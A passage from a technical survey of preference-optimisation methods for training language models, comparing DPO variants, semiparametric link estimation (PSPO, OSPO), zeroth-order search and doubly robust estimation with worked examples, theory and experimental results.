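Strict rankings are awkward when responses tie, as they often do when a program checks whether an answer is correct. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, propose Graph DPO for this case. It sorts responses into classes by score and contrasts each response $i$ with the set $N(i)$ of all responses in worse classes:

$$\ell_i=\log\Big(1+\sum_{j\in N(i)}e^{-(r_i-r_j)}\Big).$$

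Tied responses do not enter each other's terms. With two responses, one better than the other, the loss is exactly DPO's.

Putting the sum inside the logarithm concentrates training on the hardest comparison. Suppose a correct response scores 3 higher than each of four wrong ones but 1 lower than a fifth. The comparison with the fifth receives 93% of the gradient weight under Graph DPO and 79% under the all-pairs loss.

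Liu, Sun and colleagues trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models on eight fresh responses to each prompt. With no model solutions added to the data, Graph DPO solved 92.4% of problems in GSM8K (school mathematics), 87.4% in MATH-500 (competition mathematics) and, on their measure, 72.9% in APPS (programming). DPO, given only the best and worst of the same eight responses, reached 87.1%, 82.7% and 68.4%. Preference ranking optimisation, which uses the Plackett-Luce loss and so must order tied responses arbitrarily, reached 88.8%, 82.3% and 68.8%.

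On the two mathematics benchmarks, every answer is either right or wrong, so the graph has only two layers and its depth can't explain the gains. Part of the gain may not come from the graph at all. When Liu, Sun and colleagues limited Graph DPO to two responses for each GSM8K prompt, its preference loss became the same as DPO's, yet it scored 88.8%, higher than the DPO baseline, which used a pair chosen from eight responses. The KL penalty they add during training may have helped. Increasing the number of responses from two to four raised the score to 92.0%, and using eight added only another 0.4 points.

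Graph DPO's terms do not generally combine to give the likelihood of the partial order. For example, if two correct responses and one wrong one have equal implied rewards, the wrong response comes last with probability 1/3 under Plackett-Luce. Graph DPO has one term for each correct response, each corresponding to a probability of 1/2, and these probabilities multiply to 1/4. The product is too low because it treats two comparisons with the same wrong response as independent. *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) computes the exact likelihood by adding the Plackett-Luce probabilities of all complete rankings that agree with the partial order.

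Yamashita and colleagues are also more cautious in interpreting test results than Graph DPO, which used the fraction of tests passed on APPS. In their example, one program passes tests 1 and 2, a second passes only test 3, and a third passes only test 1. Graph DPO would place the first program above both of the others. Yamashita and colleagues infer only that the first is better than the third, because the second passes a test that the first fails.

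On a small program-writing task, their method reached a 90% chance of a fully correct program in all five runs for each of three targets, after sampling about 100,000 programs. When the likelihood was the same but the programs were ordered by pass rate, training took longer on two of the targets, and on the third, two of the five runs did not reach 90% within 512,000 programs. Since the loss was the same, the difference came from the comparisons that the pass rate added.

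### Contrasts between responses to different prompts

Relative preference optimisation, which Yin, Wang and colleagues proposed in 2024, contrasts responses across prompts. Annotators label pairs within each prompt as usual, and the developer infers that a response preferred on one prompt should score above a response rejected on another. The simplest such loss applies DPO's logistic curve to the difference between the two responses' implied rewards. Liu, Sun and colleagues mention the approach as related to their method but don't test it.

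Comparing one prompt's preferred response with another prompt's rejected response is unreliable, because preference labels determine rewards only up to a constant for each prompt, which cancels only when both responses are to the same prompt. Suppose the optimal policy has implied rewards of −1 and −2 for two responses to one prompt, both worse than the reference model's usual output, and 2 and 1 for two good responses to another. Both pairs are in the right order with a margin of 1. But the first prompt's preferred response is 2 below the second prompt's rejected response, so the loss would push the policy to reverse a correct difference. The error is smaller if the prompts are so similar that their constants are nearly equal.

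PoP-DPO avoids the problem by always adding two such contrasts together:

$$s_i+s_j=\big[h(x_i,y_{w,i})-h(x_j,y_{l,j})\big]+\big[h(x_j,y_{w,j})-h(x_i,y_{l,i})\big].$$

Each prompt's constant appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In the example, the contrasts are −2 and 4, which sum to 2, as they should for two margins of 1.

### What one pair for each prompt cannot reveal

According to Cho, almost all open-source preference datasets consist of pairs. If each prompt has only one pair and the policy is unrestricted, every link fits the data equally well. Suppose 73.1% of annotators prefer the first response. The reward gap is then 1.00 under the logistic link, 0.98 under the probit link (scaled to the same slope at zero) and 1.46 under the position-bias link. The policy can produce any of these gaps, so all three links reproduce the 73.1% exactly.

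The choice of link still affects the policy. If 94.0% of annotators agree on a second prompt, the logistic link implies a gap of 2.76 for that prompt and the position-bias link a gap of 2.00. The second gap is 2.8 times the first under one link and 1.4 times under the other, which changes how the policy divides its KL budget between the prompts. More labels on the same two pairs would not show which ratio is right.

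A third response to the same prompt makes it possible to check the link. Three responses have three preference probabilities but only two free reward gaps, because the largest gap must equal the sum of the other two. With $K$ responses, $K(K-1)/2$ probabilities depend on $K-1$ free gaps, which leaves $(K-1)(K-2)/2$ checks on the link. There are no checks with two responses, one with three, three with four and 21 with eight.

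In the A, B, C example, the two short steps have log-odds of 2.76 and 0.24, so Bradley-Terry predicts that C beats A in 4.7% of comparisons. C actually wins about once in 800. In 100 comparisons, C would most likely never win, but under Bradley-Terry the chance of that is less than 1%.

Milder errors are much harder to detect. Suppose the true link is probit and both steps are reward gaps of 1. Annotators then prefer the better response 73.5% of the time on each step and 89.5% of the time on the long comparison, where Bradley-Terry predicts 88.4%. That difference would take over 7,000 labels on each of the three pairs to reach two standard errors. A failed check also doesn't identify the cause, since cycles and mixed annotators produce triangle-curl too.

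Real policies are restricted, so a wrong link can show up even when each prompt has only two responses. For example, a network might score each response as the sum of its clarity and accuracy. If the responses differ in clarity on one prompt, in accuracy on another, and in both on a third, the three preference probabilities must satisfy the same addition rule as a triangle of comparisons among three responses. But if they break it, the cause may be the network rather than the link, because clarity and accuracy might not add. Three responses to a single prompt test the link without such an assumption. Kallus's guarantee for data with one labelled pair per prompt also depends on a limited policy class that carries information from one prompt to another.

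Estimating the curve that human annotators follow requires overlapping pairs with enough human labels to estimate how often people disagree. The main LiPO experiments and Graph DPO use eight responses to each prompt, but a labelling model or a correctness check fixes the order, so the labels contain no human noise from which to estimate the curve.

### Choosing which pairs to label

Human labels are expensive and responses are cheap, so a developer can generate many responses and pay for labels on only some of the pairs. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, work out which pairs are worth the money. They measure a policy by its expected reward minus the KL penalty, and prove that with $n$ labels DPO falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

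$$\frac1n\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big),$$

once $n$ is large enough. The matrix $\Sigma_D$ records how much the chosen pairs reveal about each direction in which the policy's parameters could move, and $\dagger$ denotes a pseudo-inverse. The matrix $I$ (the Fisher information) records how much each direction changes the policy. The trace is therefore large when the labels neglect directions that matter. A lower bound of the same form applies to any method of estimating the policy from those labels. Both matrices depend on the unknown optimal policy, so Han and colleagues evaluate them at the reference policy, before collecting any labels.

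In simulations this substitute did nearly as well as the ideal design. Choosing responses in proportion to their probability under the reference policy did poorly, because it kept returning to a few likely responses. Han and colleagues then tested the method on language models:

- For film reviews, they trained GPT-2-large on 175 comparisons. In one version they chose 175 of 1,000 prompts with two responses each, and in the other they chose one of the 28 pairs among eight responses to each of 175 prompts. Both gave more reward at a given divergence than an arbitrary selection.
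- For dialogue, they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on half or 60% of the 160,800 pairs in the Anthropic data. GPT-4.1 preferred the resulting responses more often than those of a model trained on the same number of pairs taken from the start of the dataset.

Arbitrary selection is a weak baseline, and the theory assumes that labels follow Bradley-Terry. Under that assumption, the choice of pairs affects only how quickly DPO approaches the right policy. If the assumption is wrong, the choice also affects which policy DPO approaches, as in the A, B, C example, so a design that is efficient under Bradley-Terry could converge quickly on the wrong policy.

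Using labels efficiently needn't conflict with checking the link, however. For three responses that are equally likely under the reference policy, the trace is 2/3 if the labels are split evenly over all three pairs and 8/9 if they cover only A against B and B against C. Using only those two pairs requires a third more labels for the same bound and leaves out A against C, the comparison that would test the link. The film-review experiment that selected one pair for each prompt could not test the link this way, even though eight responses were available.

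## Replacing the logistic link: other fixed losses and links learned from data

Besides collecting more comparisons, a developer who doubts the logistic curve can replace it with another fixed curve or with one learned together with the policy during training.

### Squared and hinge losses

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of losses that average $f(\beta s)$ over the data, where $s$ is the margin and $f$ is a convex function that decreases at zero. The logistic loss $f(u)=\log(1+e^{-u})$ gives DPO, the squared loss $(u-1)^2$ gives identity preference optimisation (IPO), and the hinge loss $\max(0,1-u)$ gives the preference part of SLiC.

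Suppose a share $p$ of annotators prefers the first response of a pair, and let $u$ be $\beta$ times the first response's lead in implied reward. The expected squared loss is

$$p(u-1)^2+(1-p)(u+1)^2,$$

with derivative $2u-2(2p-1)$, so it is lowest at $u=2p-1$. IPO's target is therefore a linear function of the preference probability. At a three-to-one split the target is 0.5, and at a unanimous vote it is 1. DPO's targets are 1.10 and infinity. The difference at unanimity matters because most pairs have only one label, which looks unanimous to a flexible policy. As Tang and colleagues note, the logistic loss then keeps pushing the margin up, whereas the squared loss pulls it back once it passes its target. The hinge loss is lowest at $u=1$ whenever $p$ is above one half, so its target records which response the majority prefers and nothing about the size of the majority.

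In the A, B, C example, where the true gap between A and B is twice the gap between B and C, IPO's targets are 0.881 for A over B, 0.119 for B over C and 0.998 for A over C. The first two targets sum to 1.000, almost equal to the third, so three scores can meet all the targets almost perfectly. IPO reproduces every preference probability to within 0.05 percentage points, compared with DPO's errors of 2.4 points. But IPO's fitted gaps are 0.880 and 0.118, a ratio of 7.4 to 1 instead of the true 2 to 1.

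A good fit therefore doesn't prove that the link is right, even when the data include a complete triangle. A linear link with gaps of 7.4 to 1 and the position-bias link with gaps of 2 to 1 predict almost the same labels. Data on more responses can distinguish the two links. If response D has a reward of −0.9, annotators prefer C to D 54.2% of the time. A linear link adds the gap between C and D to the gap between B and C and predicts that B beats D in 60.1% of comparisons, but the true figure is 91.6%.

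IPO's ratio can be read as a ratio of win-rate differences. Tang and colleagues point out that if both responses in each comparison are independent draws from a distribution $\mu$, the squared loss makes a response's reward equal to its win rate against $\mu$, up to a constant (and, in the units used here, a factor of 2). Against a random choice among the three responses, A wins 81.3% of the time, B 37.3% and C 31.4%, counting a response's comparison with itself as half a win. The differences are 44.0 and 5.9 points, again a ratio of 7.4 to 1. A developer who wants a policy with a high win rate would regard these gaps as correct, but they are wrong for someone who wants high average reward.

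With the hinge loss, the fitted gaps in this example are equal. The average reward is still close to optimal. At a KL budget of 0.2, it is 2.121 for both IPO and the hinge loss, 2.118 for DPO and 2.131 for the optimal policy.

The choice of $f$ also matters little while the policy stays close to the reference. Tang and colleagues expand the loss around a margin of zero and find that any smooth $f$ behaves like the squared loss with $\beta$ multiplied by $|f''(0)/f'(0)|$. This factor is ½ for the logistic loss, so DPO initially behaves like IPO with half the $\beta$. In their experiments, which included a summarisation task, different losses reached similar trade-offs between performance and distance from the reference when $\beta$ was tuned separately for each. This is somewhat reassuring about the choice of loss, but it is weak evidence about the link, because policies that stay near the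 reference never reach margins where the curves differ much.

### Ratio matching and proper losses

A different loss doesn't always mean a different link. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, start from the quantity $R=e^{-\beta s}$, which is the odds that DPO assigns against the observed label. They train the policy to match $R$ to the true odds and measure the mismatch with a Bregman divergence, a family of error measures that each come from a convex function. One choice gives DPO. Another gives the loss $R+\log R$, whose expected value on a pair is

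$$p\,(e^{-u}-u)+(1-p)\,(e^{u}+u).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $e^u=\frac{p}{1-p}$, so $u$ is the preference log-odds, as in DPO. Kim and colleagues prove that every member of their family has DPO's optimum if the model has enough capacity, so the logistic link remains and only the weight on each example changes. They justify the change on the grounds that models have limited capacity and optimisation is imperfect. Their best loss produced dialogue responses with a higher win rate and more diversity than DPO's. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it reached a length-controlled win rate of 55.9% against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.

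When the link is wrong, the members of the family no longer give the same result. In the A, B, C example, the loss $R+\log R$ gives gaps of 3.42 and 1.02, a ratio of 3.3 to 1, while DPO's ratio is nearly 10 to 1. The improvement is luck, because the loss contains no information about the annotators' actual curve.

*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general account based on proper losses. A loss on predicted probabilities is proper if its expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true probability. DPO combines a proper loss, the log loss, with the logistic link. IPO can be read the same way, as squared error on a predicted probability of $(1+u)/2$. The loss and the link are separate choices. A proper loss lets an unrestricted model find the right probability whatever the link, and the link determines which reward difference that probability stands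 for.

Zhou and colleagues extend DPO's derivation in several directions. They replace the KL penalty with any Bregman divergence, allow annotators to abstain, and admit losses that are not convex in the margin. Their framework also covers common additions to DPO such as target margins and length normalisation. They prove that choice probabilities satisfying their axioms have the form

$$p(y\succ y'\mid x)=F\big(u(x,y)-u(x,y')\big),$$

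where $u$ is a utility function and $F$ is strictly increasing, with $F(z)+F(-z)\le1$ to leave room for abstention. So they still assume that preferences depend on a difference between two numbers. According to Zhou and colleagues, any admissible choice of loss and reward formula can go with any human choice model in the framework. That frees a developer from justifying a new loss by Bradley-Terry, but it doesn't say which curve annotators follow.

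One of their axioms, applied to single responses, suggests a check that needs no link. If annotators prefer A to B at least as often as A′ to B′, and B to C at least as often as B′ to C′, then they must also prefer A to C at least as often as A′ to C′. A shared reward with any increasing link satisfies this condition because the reward gaps add up. The two-to-one cycle violates it. Let A, B and C be the cycle's three responses, and let A′, B′ and C′ all be the same response, so that annotators split evenly between them. Annotators prefer A to B and B to C two thirds of the time, which is more than half, but they prefer A to C only a third of the time. Unlike triangle-curl, this condition can distinguish a wrong link from a cycle, although noisy estimates of the rates would make it hard to apply.

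### PSPO: fitting the link by isotonic regression

Instead of choosing a curve, Kallus proposes two methods that learn it. Profiled semiparametric preference optimisation (PSPO) adapts an estimator that Cosslett introduced for choice data in 1983. From the index $t_i$ (the first response's lead in implied reward) and the label $z_i$ of each comparison, PSPO scores a policy by the highest likelihood that any non-decreasing link $\Psi$ can give the labels:

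$$L(\theta)=\sup_{\Psi\uparrow}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[z_i\log\Psi(t_i)+(1-z_i)\log\big(1-\Psi(t_i)\big)\Big].$$

For a given policy, the pool adjacent violators algorithm finds the best $\Psi$ exactly. It sorts the comparisons by index and starts with each label as its own estimate. Wherever an estimate is larger than the next one, the algorithm replaces both with their average, and it then checks whether the new block is out of order with its neighbours. With five comparisons it might go like this:

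| Index | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After pooling 0.2 and 0.8 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| After adding −0.5 to the block | 0 | ⅔ | ⅔ | ⅔ | 1 |

The result is a step function with values 0, ⅔ and 1. Its total log-likelihood is $2\log\frac23+\log\frac13=-1.91$, all from the middle block.

Training the policy should then, in principle, lower the index of the comparison at 0.8, which is labelled 0 but ranks above two comparisons labelled 1. But the likelihood depends only on the order of the indices. It stays at −1.91 while that index falls from 0.8 to 0.2, jumps to −1.39 when the index passes 0.2, and jumps to 0 when it passes −0.5. Like the exact AUC, the objective is piecewise constant, so a gradient method has no slope to follow.

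Kallus therefore alternates between the curve and the policy. He fits the link to the current indices, joins the steps with interpolated values, holds this link fixed for several gradient steps on the policy, and then refits. With the link fixed, the derivative of one comparison's log-likelihood with respect to its index is

$$\frac{\big(z-\Psi(t)\big)\,\Psi'(t)}{\Psi(t)\,\big(1-\Psi(t)\big)}.$$

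For the logistic curve, $\Psi'=\Psi(1-\Psi)$, and this reduces to $z-\Psi(t)$, the weight that DPO uses. For a fitted curve, the slope $\Psi'$ can be zero. If straight lines join the five fitted values above, the curve is flat from −0.5 to 0.8. Slightly lowering the misplaced comparison's index would leave its predicted probability at ⅔, so it would not reduce the loss. Isotonic regression creates flat stretches precisely where the labels disagree with the current order.

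Kallus proves that PSPO is consistent, meaning that the error $\rho$ in the implied rewards goes to zero as the dataset grows. The proof assumes the realisability, coverage and identification conditions that he also uses for ranking. It also requires that sample frequencies approach the true ones uniformly over all indices in the class, cut at any threshold, and that no index gives many comparisons exactly the same value. Finally, the class must remain compact after rescaling. Otherwise, an index could become ever more complicated while shrinking towards zero, and a scale-free objective wouldn't penalise this. Kallus gives no convergence rate for PSPO, so the theorem can't be used to calculate how much data a given accuracy requires.

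### OSPO: estimating the preference rate at each index value

Orthogonalised semiparametric preference optimisation (OSPO) replaces the best increasing curve with an ordinary regression. It follows the 1993 estimator of Klein and Spady. For a policy $\theta$, define the preference rate at an index value $u$ as

$$g_\theta(u)=P\big(z=1\mid t_\theta=u\big).$$

At the optimal policy, $g_\theta$ is the true link, but at other policies it is only the share of labels equal to 1 among comparisons with the same index $t_\theta$, and it may not increase with the index. OSPO estimates $g_\theta$ and chooses the policy that maximises the likelihood of the labels, using $\hat g_\theta(t_\theta)$ as the predicted probability that a label is 1.

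Kernel regression supplies the estimate. It is a weighted average of labels,

$$\hat g_\theta(u)=\frac{\sum_j K\big((u-t_j)/b\big)\,z_j}{\sum_j K\big((u-t_j)/b\big)},$$

where $K$ is usually a bell curve and the bandwidth $b$ sets how far away a comparison can be and still count. Kallus makes $b$ proportional to the standard deviation of the index, so that rescaling the index changes nothing. He also recommends leaving each comparison out of its own estimate, because otherwise its label would help to predict itself. For the comparison at 0.2 in the table above, a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 0.5 gives nearly all the weight to the neighbours at −0.5 (label 1) and 0.8 (label 0). The estimate is 0.44, which is below one half because the neighbour labelled 0 is slightly closer.

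It might seem that errors in this regression would damage the policy as badly as a wrong fixed link. They do less harm because OSPO refits the curve for each policy. Suppose the true rate at some index value is $g$ and the regression gives $g+\Delta$. The labels there average $g$, so the expected log-likelihood is

$$g\log(g+\Delta)+(1-g)\log(1-g-\Delta).$$

Its derivative with respect to $\Delta$ is zero at $\Delta=0$, and a small error lowers it by about $\frac{\Delta^2}{2g(1-g)}$, so halving the regression error cuts the reduction to about a quarter. If $g=0.6$, an error of 0.05 lowers it by 0.0054 and an error of 0.025 lowers it by 0.0013.

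Moreover, the ranking of policies changes only if this effect differs between them. Kallus's bound contains the regression error through the terms $\Gamma\zeta+\zeta^2$, where $\zeta$ is the largest typical size of the error over all policies and $\Gamma$ is how quickly the error changes as the index moves away from the optimal one. Both terms are products of two small quantities, whereas an error in a fixed link such as DPO's generally shifts the best-fitting policy by an amount proportional to the error.

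### The wrong sign

OSPO's regression curve is free to decrease, so its objective has the same value for the optimal index and its negative. Reversing the sign of every implied reward, so that $t$ becomes $-t$, mirrors the curve and leaves every predicted probability unchanged. A policy built from the negative index would favour the responses that annotators like least. PSPO avoids this problem because its curve cannot decrease, and ranking avoids it because reversing the index turns an AUC of 0.9 into 0.1.

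Kallus fixes the sign after training by averaging the product of the index $t_\theta$ and the label $z$ over separate comparisons. If the data list the two responses in random order, the index averages zero, so this average estimates the covariance between the index and the label. The covariance should be positive, because the response with the higher reward wins more often. If it is negative, the developer reverses the sign of the implied rewards before choosing the temperature.

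Kallus bounds the chance that this step picks the wrong sign. When the index is correct apart from scale and sign, the bound is

$$\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{\mathbb{E}[t^{*2}]}{\big(\mathbb{E}[t^*z]\big)^2},$$

where $m$ is the number of separate comparisons and $t^*$ is the optimal policy's index. In the A, B, C example this equals $7.1/m$, or 0.7% with 1,000 comparisons. One bit is easy to learn from labels that already have to determine a whole policy.

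A free curve can leave more than the sign undetermined. With unlimited data on A, B and C alone, any scores that give the six ordered comparisons different leads tie for the best OSPO objective, even if the leads are in the wrong order, because the curve can assign each lead its own rate. PSPO requires the right order but, like the exact AUC, accepts any ratio of the two gaps greater than 1 to 1. Learning the link therefore doesn't remove the need for varied comparisons across many prompts. OSPO's theory relies on the same margin condition as the ranking theory, except that the straight line may have a negative slope.

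### Convergence rates compared with ranking

For OSPO, Kallus proves a rate. Let the complexity of the index class be such that the logarithm of the number of indices needed to approximate every member to within $\epsilon$ grows like $\epsilon^{-p}$. Apart from constants and a term for the confidence level, the error in the implied rewards is then at most

$$(1+\Gamma)\,\varrho_n+\Gamma\zeta+\zeta^2,\qquad \varrho_n=\begin{cases}\sqrt{v\log n/n} & \text{if } p=0,\\ n^{-1/(2+p)} & \text{if } 0<p<2,\end{cases}$$

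where $v$ again measures the size of a class of finite complexity. At $p=2$ the rate is $n^{-1/4}$ up to logarithms.

The regression terms are negligible only if the preference rate is smooth enough as a function of the index. If the rate only has a bounded slope, ordinary kernel regression contributes an error of about $n^{-1/3}$, which dominates when $p$ is below 1. Kallus shows that local-polynomial regression, which fits a low-degree polynomial around each index value instead of a constant, reduces this error to below $n^{-1/2}$ once the rate has somewhat more than one and a half derivatives. This smoothness condition must hold for every policy in the class, not just the optimal one, and that seems difficult to verify for a language model.

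The ranking theorem uses a different measure of complexity, so comparing the two requires converting one measure to the other. A small error in the index can reverse the order of many comparisons whose indices are close together. If the index has a bounded density, guaranteeing a ranking disagreement of at most $\epsilon$ requires approximating the index to within about $\epsilon^{3/2}$. An index class with exponent $p$ therefore counts as a ranking class with exponent $3p/2$.

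This conversion causes the difference between $n^{-1/4}$ for OSPO and $n^{-1/12}$ for exact AUC maximisation at $p=2$. The difference is smaller for simpler classes. At $p=0.5$ the exponents are $-0.40$ and $-0.29$, and for classes of finite complexity the two rates are the same apart from constants. All of these rates are upper bounds proved by Kallus, so they don't establish how far apart the methods' actual errors are.

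### Making the learned links trainable

The theorems assume that a developer can find the best policy for each objective, while practical training takes a limited number of noisy gradient steps. Kallus adds several measures to keep those steps stable:

- **Clipping.** A fitted probability of 0 or 1 makes the loss infinite when the opposite label appears. In the language-model runs, OSPO's estimates stayed between 0.0001 and 0.9999.
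- **Memory.** A batch of four comparisons is far too small for a regression. OSPO stores up to 4,096 past indices with their labels and discards the oldest first. Training treats the stored values as constants, so gradients pass only through the index of the current comparison.
- **Smoothing.** For the language model, PSPO replaced straight-line interpolation with a smoother rule and refitted the curve every 50 gradient steps.
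- **A logistic component.** In the same runs, both methods mixed 5% of the logistic curve into the fitted one, to supply a gradient where the fit is flat.

The logistic component probably matters most at the start. If the policy starts out equal to the reference, every comparison has an index of zero, so the best fitted curve is a constant. The logistic component then supplies the only useful slope, which should also point the first steps towards the correct sign. As training continues, the stored values become outdated because they come from earlier versions of the policy. Even with these measures, Kallus found both methods less stable than PoP-DPO on a language model.

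He suggests a simpler variant that nobody has analysed for policies. It trains an initial policy, perhaps with PSPO, estimates the link once from that policy's indices, and then trains again with the link fixed. If the estimated link is not increasing, sorting its values makes it increasing without making it less accurate. The second stage would be as easy to run as DPO with an unusual link. Its accuracy would depend on the initial policy, whose error is hard to bound because PSPO has no known convergence rate.

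When the policy class does not contain the optimal policy, PSPO favours the policy that fits best under an increasing curve, and OSPO favours the one that fits best under its own regression. As with ranking, neither policy is necessarily the one in the class closest to the optimal policy.

### Policy search with fresh comparisons

A developer who can keep asking annotators for judgements can avoid estimating the curve altogether. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, require only that the link is increasing, smooth and symmetric, with a positive slope at zero. Each round of their method has four steps:

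1. Add a small random change to all the policy's parameters.
2. Generate results from the original policy and from the changed one.
3. Ask which results are better, several times if possible, and take a majority vote.
4. Move the parameters in the direction of the change if the changed policy won, and in the opposite direction if it lost.

The vote estimates only the sign of the difference in average reward, so the shape of the link shouldn't matter. A random direction that improves the policy is positively correlated with the gradient, so many steps in such directions move the policy towards higher reward.

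Majorities and averages can disagree, though. Suppose the original policy always earns a reward of 0, while the changed policy earns 1 in 60% of cases and −5 in the rest. The changed policy is worse by 1.4 on average, but it still wins about 60% of single comparisons if annotators nearly always pick the better result. Zhang and Ying therefore compare batches, assuming that the annotator judges the average reward of $D$ results against the average of $D$ others. Averages over large batches are close to the policies' true averages. But Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to judge the average quality of a large batch.

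They prove that the expected size of the gradient at a randomly chosen round is, up to logarithms, at most of order

$$\sqrt d\,\left(\sqrt{\frac HT}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma'(0)}\,N^{1/4}}+\sqrt{\varepsilon_D}\right).$$

Here $d$ is the number of parameters, $H$ the length of an episode, $T$ the number of rounds, $N$ the number of votes in each round and $\sigma'(0)$ the slope of the link at zero. The last term is the smallest difference between policies that batches of size $D$ can reveal, and it shrinks as $D$ grows. A small gradient means only that no small change to the policy would improve it much, so the policy could still be far from the best one.

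Zhang and Ying tested the method on two simulated robots, with synthetic annotators whose link was either logistic or linear. The competing methods always assumed a logistic link. All methods used one comparison per round, and each reported result is an average return over 50 runs.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
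| ZPG (random search that inverts the assumed link) | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

ZPG is the most informative comparison because, like Sign-SZPO, it searches in random directions. ZPG did slightly better than Sign-SZPO when its assumed link was correct. When that link was wrong, ZPG lost 250 to 390 points, while Sign-SZPO lost about 50. Zhang and Ying explain that ZPG still finds the right direction under a wrong link but takes steps of the wrong size. Online DPO was far behind even with the correct link, so most of its deficit has another cause.

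The bound grows with the square root of the number of parameters, which is a serious obstacle for language models. The robots' policies were much smaller networks, with two hidden layers of 64 units. The method also can't use a stored preference dataset, because every vote has to compare the current policy with a new variant of it.

### Doubly robust preference optimisation

Optimising win rate requires no reward, and therefore no link. In *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) maximise the probability that annotators prefer the policy's response to one from the reference policy, minus a KL penalty. Their method, DRPO, needs a preference model $\hat g$, which predicts the probability that one response is preferred to another, and an estimate $\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ of the policy that generated the data.

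For one labelled comparison of $y_1$ and $y_2$, the estimate of the win rate is

$$\frac12\sum_{a=1}^2\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(x,y,y_a)\big]+\frac12\big[w(y_1)-w(y_2)\big]\big[z-\hat g(x,y_1,y_2)\big],\qquad w(y)=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The sum is the preference model's prediction for new responses from the policy. The rest is a correction, which compares the observed label with the prediction and gives more weight to responses that the policy favours. If the preference model is right, the errors $z-\hat g$ average zero, and so does the correction, even if the weights are wrong. The weighted errors cancel the preference model's bias if the reference policy is right. The estimate is "doubly robust", meaning that it is consistent if either one is correct. When both are slightly wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors.

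This protection is useful when a developer generates both responses from the reference policy and so knows its probabilities exactly. The preference model could then assume the wrong link, or no sensible link, without biasing the estimate in a large sample. However, an implied reward of 5 gives a weight of 148, so a few comparisons can dominate the average. Xu and colleagues cap the weights to keep training stable, which brings back some of the bias.

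The estimator was tested on film reviews, where the true win rate of a trained policy could be computed (68.1%). Even when the preference model returned random numbers, the error became small with enough data as long as the reference policy was correct. When both the preference model and the reference policy were wrong, the error barely fell beyond 800 comparisons.

Xu and colleagues also compared trained models, with GPT-4o as judge. On Reddit summaries, DRPO with a Bradley-Terry preference model won between 57.5% and 98.5% of comparisons with seven variants of DPO, and also beat DPO and PPO. This is poor evidence about links, because they chose the dataset for its wrong reference policy. The 98.5% was against IPO, which has the same objective as DRPO when data are unlimited, so such a wide margin must come from estimation or tuning. They used the Anthropic dialogues to test the effect of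 a wrong preference model. On these, DRPO with a Bradley-Terry model was about level with DPO, and DRPO with the general preference model proposed by Zhang and colleagues did best.

DRPO would not recover the reward gaps in the A, B, C example even with perfect components. Without limits on the policy class, the optimal policy reweights each response by the exponential of that response's win rate against the reference. With a uniform reference, the gaps between those win rates are in a ratio of 7.4 to 1, as in IPO. Under Bradley-Terry, the response with the highest reward also has the highest win rate, so maximising reward and maximising win rate agree if the KL penalty is negligible, but they can divide probability differently if it is substantial.

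*Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026), which cites Kallus, uses related statistical methods to evaluate finished models.

### What each method requires

The table sets these methods beside DPO and the ranking methods. "Nothing" in the third column means that training estimates only the policy.

| Method | Assumption about the link | What it must also estimate | Difficulty of optimisation |
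|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Logistic | Nothing | Easy |
| Ratio matching | Logistic | Nothing | Easy, but some versions give misordered pairs very large gradients |
| PoP-DPO | Logistic for its target to be correct | Nothing | Easy, but the result depends on how comparisons are batched |
| IPO | Linear, if the aim is reward; none, if the aim is win rate | Nothing | Easy |
| Hinge loss (SLiC) | Uses only the majority's choice, so it doesn't recover reward gaps | Nothing | Easy |
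| Exact AUC (RSPO) | One increasing curve for all prompts | Nothing | Gradients are zero almost everywhere |
| PSPO | One increasing curve for all prompts | The curve, by isotonic regression | Hard: the objective is a staircase and the curve needs regular refitting |
| OSPO | One smooth, increasing curve for all prompts | The preference rate at each index value, and the sign | Hard: needs a bandwidth, stored comparisons and clipping |
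| Sign-SZPO | Increasing, smooth and symmetric | Which of two policies is better, in every round | Simple steps, but very many of them, each with new judgements |
| DRPO | None, because the aim is win rate | A preference model, and the reference policy if unknown | Moderate: needs new samples during training and limits on large weights |

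## Experiments with deliberately altered links

Kallus compared DPO with PoP-DPO, PSPO and OSPO in two simulations, one with a small network and one with a language model. In both, a program generated the preference labels from a known reward, so Kallus could change the link while keeping the reward the same.

### A small network and a known reward

In the small-network test, each prompt is a list of 20 random numbers, and every prompt has the same ten possible responses. The reference policy gives each response a probability of 10%. Kallus bases the true reward on a randomly generated "teacher" neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units, which takes a prompt and assigns a probability to each response. The reward of a response is ten times the log of the ratio of its teacher probability to its reference probability.

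The training data are 1,000 comparisons. For each one, Kallus draws two responses from the reference policy and then a label from the link

$$F_s(u)=0.5\,\sigma(4(u-s))+0.5\,\sigma(4(u+s)),$$

where $u$ is the reward difference and the shift $s$ runs from 0 to 1.5 in steps of 0.25. At a shift of 0 the link is logistic. At 1.5 it is the position-bias link of the A, B, C example. The two draws are independent, so about 100 of the 1,000 comparisons set a response against itself and carry no information about the reward.

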